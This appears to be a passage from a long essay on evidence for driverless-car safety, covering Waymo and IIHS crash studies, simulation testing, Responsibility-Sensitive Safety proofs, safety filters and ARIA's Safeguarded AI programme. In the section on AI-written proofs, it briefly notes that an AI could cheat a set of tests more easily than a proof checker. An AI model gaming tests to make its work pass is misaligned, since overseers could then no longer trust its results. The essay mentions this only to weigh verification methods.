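If those 200 incidents happened over 100 million miles, a new kind of incident would occur about once every 3.3 million miles, or slightly more than once a week for a fleet of Waymo's size. Even if engineers perfectly fixed every kind of failure they had seen, without breaking anything else, about 15% of the original incident rate would remain, all from kinds they had not seen.

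The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. An analyst could group all of Waymo's school bus violations together, or separate those caused by the software's wrong priorities from those caused by the remote assistant's wrong answer. Finer categories produce more kinds that have occurred only once, and therefore a higher estimate. The method also assumes that the mix of causes stays the same, but a new city or software release would change it. Nor does it account for severity, so a new kind of incident that scrapes a kerb counts as much as one that kills someone.

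### What the fleet studies found

The evidence is much better for crashes that happen often enough to count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found a much lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

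The researchers first had to make the crash counts comparable. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of them, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

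Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The results for particular kinds of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars appeared to hit cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on three crashes and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes.

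The IIHS researchers' main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count, and their data on police involvement provide a rough check on their judgement. They reported police involvement in 68% of the crashes they rated "yes", 42% of those they rated "maybe" and 16% of those they rated "no". That is about 180 crashes in total, compared with the 159 they counted. If Waymo's count rose by the same proportion, its cars would still have crashed 64% less often than people, instead of 68%.

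Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
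| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

These reductions imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If chance variation in Waymo's count were the only source of error, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, the figures imply 3 crashes against an expected 58, and the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for either reduction, and a biased comparison with human drivers would be a better one.

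Waymo benefits from favorable results, and its employees wrote the main peer-reviewed papers behind these figures. But it publishes the crash lists and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

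Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in federal data, which made it possible to include every operator. Every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so across all human drivers the two roles are equally common. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times as often as they were the struck one, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23.

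A car that brakes abruptly could produce that ratio by getting hit more often. The IIHS results count against this explanation, because other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven ones, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. In Waymo's own data, rear-end collisions have fallen by 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, and now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

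Jang also found a reason to be careful with companies' crash descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read the descriptions recognised only 7 of them. Jang used the contact records for the rear-end result. The IIHS researchers relied on the descriptions, so they may have missed some crashes of this kind.

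### Objections to the comparison

Some critics think the human benchmark is too low. Streetsblog (2026) made this objection in its coverage of the IIHS study, and Teoh and colleagues themselves wrote that beating human crash rates doesn't make a fleet "safe". The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It adds that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

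Waymo would still have an advantage against a much stricter benchmark, however. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction would still be 64%. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than even people driving recent models, which have better safety features.

The choice of roads is a more serious problem. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. The researchers removed freeways from both sides but could not match the remaining streets. Slow streets make severe crashes less likely, which favours Waymo. But dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so a comparison with a whole urban area can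 be unfair to Waymo.

The human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on how it is calculated. It was 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's data. Waymo raised its figure to allow for unreported injuries and weighted it towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The allowance for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the location of the driving probably explains much of the rest.

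Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark but only about 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The 47% figure understates the reduction because Waymo's count includes injuries that the police would never have heard about. The true reduction probably lies between the two, and any single percentage is suspect.

Empty cars are another difficulty, because a crash involving one puts fewer people at risk of injury. In the IIHS crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those between human drivers.

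Scaling up Waymo's injury rate as though every car had been occupied gives a reduction of roughly 72% instead of 82%. Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty seats cannot explain most of the advantage.

None of these studies is an experiment. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's record to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well. In such a trial, doctors assign the drug at random, so the two groups are otherwise alike on average. Waymo, however, chooses the cities, streets and weather its cars drive in. Researchers can adjust for some of these choices, but their mileage data doesn't let them adjust for the time of day, and crashes are more frequent late at night.

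### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla began carrying passengers in its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Nobody can yet reliably compare its safety record with Waymo's, because calculating a crash rate requires knowing how many driverless miles the cars have covered. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive or whether a human was supervising, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

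*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, argues that robotaxi crashes in the latest federal reports grew faster than the miles driven. It also counts five interventions by remote operators, which complicate the comparison because a car isn't driving itself when a person steers it remotely. The federal crash data doesn't separate remote driving from remote advice.

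Tesla's much larger body of data comes from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system in customers' cars, so it reflects the drivers as well as the software. Motorhead counts 950 crashes involving that system in which an airbag opened between January and September 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The rise is partly due to increased use of the system, and the total doesn't measure the safety of the robotaxis.

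### Searching for failures in simulation

Since rare failures take so long to appear on the road, developers also look for them in simulation. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Stanford researcher Anthony Corso describes the search as a video game in reverse, in which the testing program wins by making the car crash. The program controls the surroundings, such as when a pedestrian steps out or how hard the car in front brakes, and changes them step by step to cause a collision.

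Finding a crash is easy but often useless because, as Corso notes, on city streets there is always some bizarre combination of events that no car could survive. More useful programs look for the most likely failure, which gives engineers something worth fixing. The most ambitious programs estimate the probability of failure. Of the nine available tools Corso and colleagues surveyed, only two did more than look for any failure, however unlikely.

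To estimate a probability, a program can make dangerous events common and then correct for having done so. Suppose that, in reality, the car in front brakes violently in one of every 100,000 encounters. The simulation makes this happen in half of its runs, 50,000 times too often, so each resulting crash counts as only 1/50,000 of a crash. If 1,000 runs produce 100 crashes, all after violent braking, the estimated chance of a crash is

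(100 / 1,000) × (1 / 50,000) = 0.000002

or one in 500,000 encounters. Ordinary random simulation would need about 500,000 runs to produce a single crash, and millions to estimate the rate. Feng and colleagues went further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), where they trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments. They reported that this sped up testing by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

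The estimate is only as accurate as the simulation's inputs. If drivers brake that hard ten times as often as the simulation assumes, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and running the simulation for longer won't correct the error. Someone still has to measure how often it happens on real roads, though this takes far fewer miles than measuring deaths because violent braking is much more common. Simulated sensors can also differ from real ones in ways that change how the software behaves.

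A simulation also contains only the kinds of events that its makers thought of or copied from the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes people make, but it is little help in finding mistakes that only software makes, such as the school bus fault.

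### The claims that the miles support

The best-supported claim is that Waymo's cars, across all software versions so far, have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in the same cities. Independent researchers and Waymo agree that the rate is lower, and plausible corrections shrink the advantage without removing it. The claim about serious injuries is nearly as well supported, although it depends on so few crashes that one missing police report could change it noticeably.

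It is still not known whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national death rate because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in the study's 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none, so it is unremarkable that Waymo had no deaths in those years.

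Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but it had only about three crashes in its serious category, which includes any fatal ones. At least one was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If human drivers averaged six fatal crashes over this distance, they would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so Waymo's record is promising but falls short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths.

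The miles support much weaker claims about anything outside these conditions. The record includes few freeway miles and hardly any snow, and Waymo's results are not evidence about Tesla's cars. Crash rates also don't measure how well a car obeys the rules of the road.

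## Driving rules proved safe before deployment

A fleet's mileage is weak evidence about its newest software. A proof could help, because engineers can recheck it after every change without driving anywhere. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They wanted self-driving cars to cause no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. They calculated that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles.

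RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It is not meant to prove that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

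### The safe following distance

The rule about the car in front leads to a formula that can be derived with school physics. If the front car is travelling at speed *v_f* and brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate *b_max*, it stops after a distance of *v_f*²/(2*b_max*). The car behind is travelling at *v_r* and takes a response time *ρ* to start braking. In the worst case it accelerates at a rate *a* during that time, so it covers *v_r·ρ* + ½*a·ρ*² and reaches a speed of *v_r* + *ρ·a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b_min*, covering at most a further (*v_r* + *ρ·a*)²/(2*b_min*) before it stops.

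The rear car must not travel further than the front car's stopping distance plus the gap between them. The smallest safe gap is therefore

*d* = max(0, *v_r·ρ* + ½*a·ρ*² + (*v_r* + *ρ·a*)²/(2*b_min*) − *v_f*²/(2*b_max*))

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is half a second, *a* is 3 m/s², *b_min* is 4 m/s² and *b_max* is 8 m/s². The rear car needs about 68 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the gap has to be about 43 metres. The two-second rule would give a gap of 40 metres.

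If wet or worn brakes slow the rear car at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 62 metres. If its engineers had assumed 4 m/s² and the car left only 43 metres, it would hit the stopped car in front at about 24 mph, even though the proof was valid under the assumed braking rate.

Engineers could choose more cautious values, but cars would then keep larger gaps and the road would carry fewer of them. If cars are five metres long, a lane moving at 45 mph carries about 1,500 an hour with 43-metre gaps and about 1,070 with 62-metre gaps. At the extreme, a car that allowed for the one in front stopping instantly would have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to set these values, which define what drivers may reasonably assume about one another.

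### From a distance to a proof

The proof also needs a rule for what the car does when the gap becomes too small. In RSS, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time. It must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

A proof by induction shows that a car that starts with a safe gap in a single lane and follows the rule will not hit the car in front, however long the journey. While the gap stays safe, the cars cannot collide, because they would have to get too close first. If the gap shrinks to *d*, the car still has just enough room to stop by following the rule. Either way, it reaches its next safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

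Similar formulas give a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car can drive alongside another in the next lane without braking. The car calculates its response to each vehicle separately and uses the strictest response, so 20 nearby vehicles require 20 calculations, rather than one for every combination of their possible actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that if every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

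Other researchers have since checked parts of this work by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel. Its method also translates the proved model into Python code while preserving the proof. This matters because a proof about equations is of little use if a programmer makes a mistake turning them into software.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast found a flaw in the original formula. It compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose both are doing 20 m/s as before, but the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The rear car can stop in a shorter distance, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car keeps accelerating for half a second after the front car starts braking, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 metres to avoid a collision.

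The 2017 proof had assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes. The theorem was true under that assumption, but it didn't cover the common case of a car with good brakes behind a heavily loaded lorry. Koopman and colleagues found this gap in the theory-first design partly by modelling the cars on a computer, and they added a term to the formula to fix it.

### What the proof leaves out

RSS assumes that the car knows where everything is. To make this plausible, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. Suppose each system makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and developers can test each system with a manageable amount of data. But fog can impair both cameras and lidar. If one in a hundred of the first system's errors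 coincides with an error in the second, both will fail together once in 3 million hours, about 300 times as often as if the errors were independent.

The model also needs assumptions about how pedestrians move. In one of the 2017 paper's examples, a pedestrian standing in a residential street moves at most 50 cm before stopping again, so a car has to be able to stop at least 50 cm away from where the pedestrian was standing. A child chasing a ball may go much further. RSS also lets a car assume a limit on how fast someone hidden behind a parked vehicle will enter the road, since otherwise it would have to drive very slowly past every parked van. That assumption is most likely to fail in cases like Waymo's Santa Monica crash, where a child ran out from behind an SUV.

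Road conditions also make the safe following distance uncertain. Koopman and colleagues calculated this distance at 25 m/s (56 mph) for different braking abilities. It was about 40 metres when both cars could brake well, but 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car could stop almost at once. A car cannot measure the brakes and tyres of the vehicle ahead, and it may not have an accurate measure of its own braking ability either. Brakes fade when they overheat, and a car slightly out of line with the one in front can have its wheels on ice while the front car's wheels are on cleared road.

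Their remedy was to divide the operational design domain into many small ones, such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers would prove the car safe for the worst case within each domain, and the software would identify which one the car was in. Weast worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye and paid for the research, so the remedy came partly from the developers. Dividing the domain avoids 700-metre gaps on a summer day, but it makes safety depend on the software identifying the domain correctly. If the software mistakes an icy bridge for a dry one, it will apply a proof that doesn't hold there.

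RSS would probably not have prevented most of the failures behind Waymo's recent recalls. A taxi that rolls slowly past a stopped school bus can keep a safe distance from everyone and still break the law. The rules cover collisions with other road users, so they don't stop a car from entering flood water or driving between cones into an empty, closed lane. RSS might have helped with the pickup truck that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix, because it allows for a range of possible movements instead of relying on a single predicted path.

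### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

The guarantee is about responsibility, which some critics consider the wrong target. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) restates the theorem: "Whoever follows the policy won't be held responsible for an accident." It also notes that if information reaches the two cars with different delays, the moment the situation became dangerous may differ between them, which makes it harder to establish who failed to respond.

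Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *The AV Blame Game* (2022) that assigning blame does not make roads safer and that people mostly use it to avoid responsibility for fixing a problem. The post criticises the industry in general, but the argument applies to any model under which a crash is acceptable if someone else was at fault. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, written after the Santa Monica crash, urged Waymo to earn trust instead of deflecting blame.

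Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, had already answered similar critics in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017). He agreed that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame. Under RSS, a car with a green light still has to brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction, and it may cross a solid line to escape a crash that someone else is causing. He also challenged critics to find a crash where blame under RSS would differ from common sense. Mobileye had found none among 37 types of scenario that cover 99.4% of some 6 million American crashes.

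That challenge is a reasonable test of how well RSS assigns blame, but not of safety. A model could assign blame perfectly and still allow crashes that a more cautious driver would have avoided. The duty to escape other people's mistakes is a better answer to Koopman, but it has the weakest guarantee of any part of RSS because nobody can prove that an escape will always exist.

### Standards and products

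RSS has considerably influenced standards. A Chinese industry alliance approved a standard in 2019 that uses RSS's definitions of a safe distance, a dangerous situation and a proper response, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a broader standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. Weast chaired the group that developed it for more than two years, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo then became acting chair, according to IEEE (2022).

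IEEE 2846 applies to any safety model, not just RSS. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider, and a separate guide explains how to choose values for them. IEEE's working group says that following the guide "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". A May 2026 amendment added more scenarios and types of road user (IEEE, 2026). Developers still largely choose the numbers that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to fix.

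Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet by 2019, and *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to a system that brakes preventively for human drivers. Volkswagen's ride service MOIA uses Mobileye's self-driving technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. Mobileye plans to launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, as Popa reported in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026). Nobody can yet compare the crash rate of a fleet built around RSS with Waymo's because, as with Tesla, mileage data is lacking.

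### Reachability and safety filters

Reachability analysis is a more general way to find out when a machine has to act to stay safe. It starts from the states that count as failures, such as touching another vehicle, and works backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, explain that this is necessary because an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which the machine cannot avoid failure later.

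Take a car heading for a stationary lorry. Its state consists of its distance from the lorry, *x*, and its speed, *v*. If it can brake at a rate *b*, it needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s² that is 25 metres, so a car 24 metres away has not hit anything yet but is certain to. The states from which a crash is unavoidable are those where

*B* = *x* − *v*²/(2*b*)

is negative. While the car brakes at *b*, the distance *x* and the stopping distance *v*²/(2*b*) shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. A car that starts braking while *B* is positive will therefore stop in time. Engineers call *B* a barrier function.

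A runtime safety filter applies this while the car is driving. The planner proposes an action, and the filter calculates the state that would result. If that state is safe, the filter allows the action, and otherwise it brakes. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second and the planner wants to hold a speed of 20 m/s. When the lorry is 28 metres away, the filter allows this, because the car will still be 26 metres away at the next check. At 26 metres it brakes, because by the next check the car would be 24 metres away and it would be too late. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the planner, which could be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

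Real traffic is much harder to analyse. Describing two moving cars might take five numbers: two for their relative position, one for the angle between them and one for each car's speed. A table with 100 values for each number has 10 billion entries. A third car adds four more numbers and makes the table 100 million times larger. Bajcsy and Fisac note that many traditional methods with formal guarantees did not scale to systems of this size. Newer methods train neural networks to approximate the boundary between safe and unsafe states, but the filter then also contains a learned component, which engineers have to check.

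Engineers also have to make assumptions about what other road users might do. If they assume the worst, the car becomes too timid even in ordinary traffic. Althoff and colleagues calculate everywhere other road users could reach, but leave out behaviour that would make those road users solely responsible for a crash. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) compares this method with RSS. Both methods can guarantee that a car will not cause a collision in the next second or two.

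One reader of David Manheim's post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, which uses RSS as an example of provable safety, doubted that a simple filter could control a sophisticated driver. The reader expected the filter either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that an RSS filter mostly has to limit the car's speed, which is easy to check. His reply is convincing for a car following another in a lane, but less so for a crowded street where people walk between the vehicles.

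Braking as a fallback can also cause harm. During San Francisco's power cut, some Waymo taxis stopped in junctions. A filter designed only to prevent collisions would have treated them as safe, even if one was blocking a fire engine.

### Verifying learned components

Even a perfect filter relies on perception, which usually involves a neural network. Many networks are built from units that output the larger of zero and their input. Each unit has two cases, so a network with *n* units can have up to 2^*n* combinations of cases. With 300 units, that is far more than any computer could check one by one.

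Verification programs therefore calculate bounds. Suppose one unit outputs max(0, *x*), another outputs max(0, −*x*), and the network adds the two outputs. If *x* is between −1 and 1, neither unit can output more than 1, so the sum cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose. At least one unit always outputs 0, so the true maximum is 1. To prove that, the program has to treat positive and negative values of *x* separately. In a large network, loose bounds accumulate over many layers, and the program may have to split the problem into an unmanageable number of cases.

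In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify properties of neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. This was a major advance at the time. Later programs can verify some properties of much larger networks. But large language models have billions of learned numbers, and the properties people care about are much harder to write down.

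This is already a problem for a car's cameras. Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers cannot state in mathematical terms that a network recognises pedestrians. They can sometimes prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular image won't change the network's output. But if the network missed the pedestrian in the original image, the proof only shows that it will also miss the pedestrian in the slightly changed versions.

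One way around this is to combine a proof with statistics. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and colleagues prove that a vehicle is safe as long as its perception errors stay within certain bounds, then estimate how reliably the network meets those bounds. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada tested the approach on a drone landing on an aircraft carrier.

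The method greatly reduces what engineers have to establish by testing, but they still need to test. To be 95% confident that fewer than one image in a million produces an error outside the bounds, they would have to test about 3 million independent images and find no such error. The images would also have to resemble what the vehicle will encounter, so distribution shift could still invalidate the result.

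### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this way of thinking to AI in general. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

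RSS roughly fits this pattern. Its world model is the equations of motion and the limits on how road users accelerate and brake. The specification is that the car must not cause a collision, and the induction argument serves as the verifier.

The main objection is that the world model and the specification are the hard parts. A simple inequality shows what is at stake:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

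Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. We can then guarantee only that the chance of harm is at most about 1%. Almost all of that 1% comes from the possible gap in the model, so improving the model could lower it far more than improving the proof.

In a comment on Manheim's post, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He said a proof would require a car's estimates of its own uncertainty to be exactly right, even for things unlike anything in its training data, which he considers impossible. Another commenter objected that RSS proves only that crashes cannot happen in an extremely simplified world, and that the whole difficulty is getting from that world to real roads.

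Writing the specification is also difficult, even for driving. RSS is supposed to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving, but *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the difference depends on what a society accepts. It also notes that nobody can derive the logical consequences of the original rules, because they are equations of motion rather than statements in formal logic, and it restates them as obligations and permissions. For a general-purpose model, a specification might have to define harm to someone's health, finances or reputation in situations that its developers never considered.

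Manheim agreed that safety in an open world cannot be proved in general, but defended the narrower goal of a car that does not cause accidents. For example, proving that a program is free of certain security flaws is worthwhile even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password. The discussion led Manheim to add "modulo assumptions" to the post's title, and one participant suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions. This is probably the best reply to the objection. To write a proof, engineers must state assumptions they might otherwise miss, and they can then test each one.

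### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, was its first director. The organisers originally planned to use advanced AI in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety.

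The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected, which left less reason to fund a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director by the time of the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, judges in it that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

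ARIA attributes the change mainly to the pace of AI progress and the growing threat of cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that guaranteed safety has failed for physical systems. The programme also still funds mathematical languages for describing those systems. But software is an easier place to start, because engineers can describe exactly what a processor should do with each instruction, which nobody can do for everything that happens on a street. There is also a precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

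Modelling can take a lot of work. To find out where AI could safely improve the supply of medicines, the team on one of ARIA's physical projects interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of models of how the supply chain works.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, which makes verification much easier. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a small program checks every step. Dalrymple argues that such a checker is also harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover every case. For driverless cars, the main benefit may be speed, because a developer could prove its collision rules again for each new release instead of waiting for millions of miles of driving to accumulate.

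However, the hard part of RSS is choosing the assumptions. The following distance takes half a page to derive, but researchers are still working out what to assume about brakes, ice and pedestrians. More generally, Ammann expects that as proving scales up, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is funding tools to help them do this.

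AI could also help with some of the modelling by translating traffic laws into formal logic, suggesting missing assumptions or searching for cases where a model and a simulation disagree. It could probably have found the 2.4 metres missing from the original RSS formula quickly. But someone still has to measure how hard drivers brake on real roads, and an AI cannot settle by proof how much risk a car should be allowed to impose on pedestrians.

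A checker cannot detect a wrong assumption about the world either. Suppose an AI proves that a car will never pass a school bus while its software records the bus's signals as active. If the software had recorded the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, a car that followed this rule could also have passed the bus, even though the proof was valid.

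## Deciding when to release and how to control updates

Proofs leave out much of what happens on real roads, and cars drive most of their miles only after release. Someone therefore has to decide whether to release a driverless car while doubts about its safety remain. Aircraft and missile engineers faced a similar decision in the 1950s.

### Fly, fix, fly

Early aircraft makers designed a plane as well as they could, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again. Engineers called this fly-fix-fly. It worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly, according to *The History of System Safety*.

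Airlines still benefit from a more careful version of iterative improvement. After an accident, investigators reconstruct the causes, engineers change the design, and the lesson eventually enters standards and regulations. Leveson (2003) explains in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that this works partly because airliner designs change slowly, so lessons from one model still apply to the next. When manufacturers introduced computerised controls and cockpit screens, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began making different kinds of mistakes. Driverless software changes much faster than airliners do, so its lessons can go out of date sooner.

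The method failed badly with the US Air Force's Atlas F missiles. Within 18 months of the 71 missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos during tests. The lift in one silo had counterweights designed only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. The designers had not considered that after an exercise the crew would have to lower the missile still full of fuel. The lift held until the last five feet, then the missile dropped and exploded. Investigators found so many other problems that the Air Force retired the system and sped up its replacement, Minuteman.

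Minuteman was the first weapon with a formal programme of system safety. This approach starts by looking for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, while the design is still on paper. Analysts ask how machines, people and their surroundings could together produce each hazard, even if every part works as specified. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors and engine software both met their specifications, but their interaction destroyed the spacecraft. Waymo's school bus fault came from a similar interaction between parts of the software.

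System safety engineers learn from accidents but don't assume the next accident will resemble the last. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit, at a cost of more than $1.2 billion. The risk analysis had covered only problems from earlier launches. It rated one software step as low risk because that step had never gone wrong, but the step turned out to be critical to the loss.

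Trial and error is acceptable when people can tolerate the harm from each error. If engineers need *k* failures to find and repair a fault, and each failure does harm *h*, the total harm is *k* × *h*. That total is small for 20 scraped bumpers, but even one failure of a nuclear warhead is too many. Driverless cars are somewhere in between, because most of their failures cause delay or minor damage but a few could kill someone. Keeping the cars on slow streets at first reduces *h*, so a limited release can be reasonable when a general one would not be.

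### The cost of waiting

Waiting also does harm, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, estimated this harm in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The 10% policy saved more lives in the long term under every set of conditions they tried, and in the short term under nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

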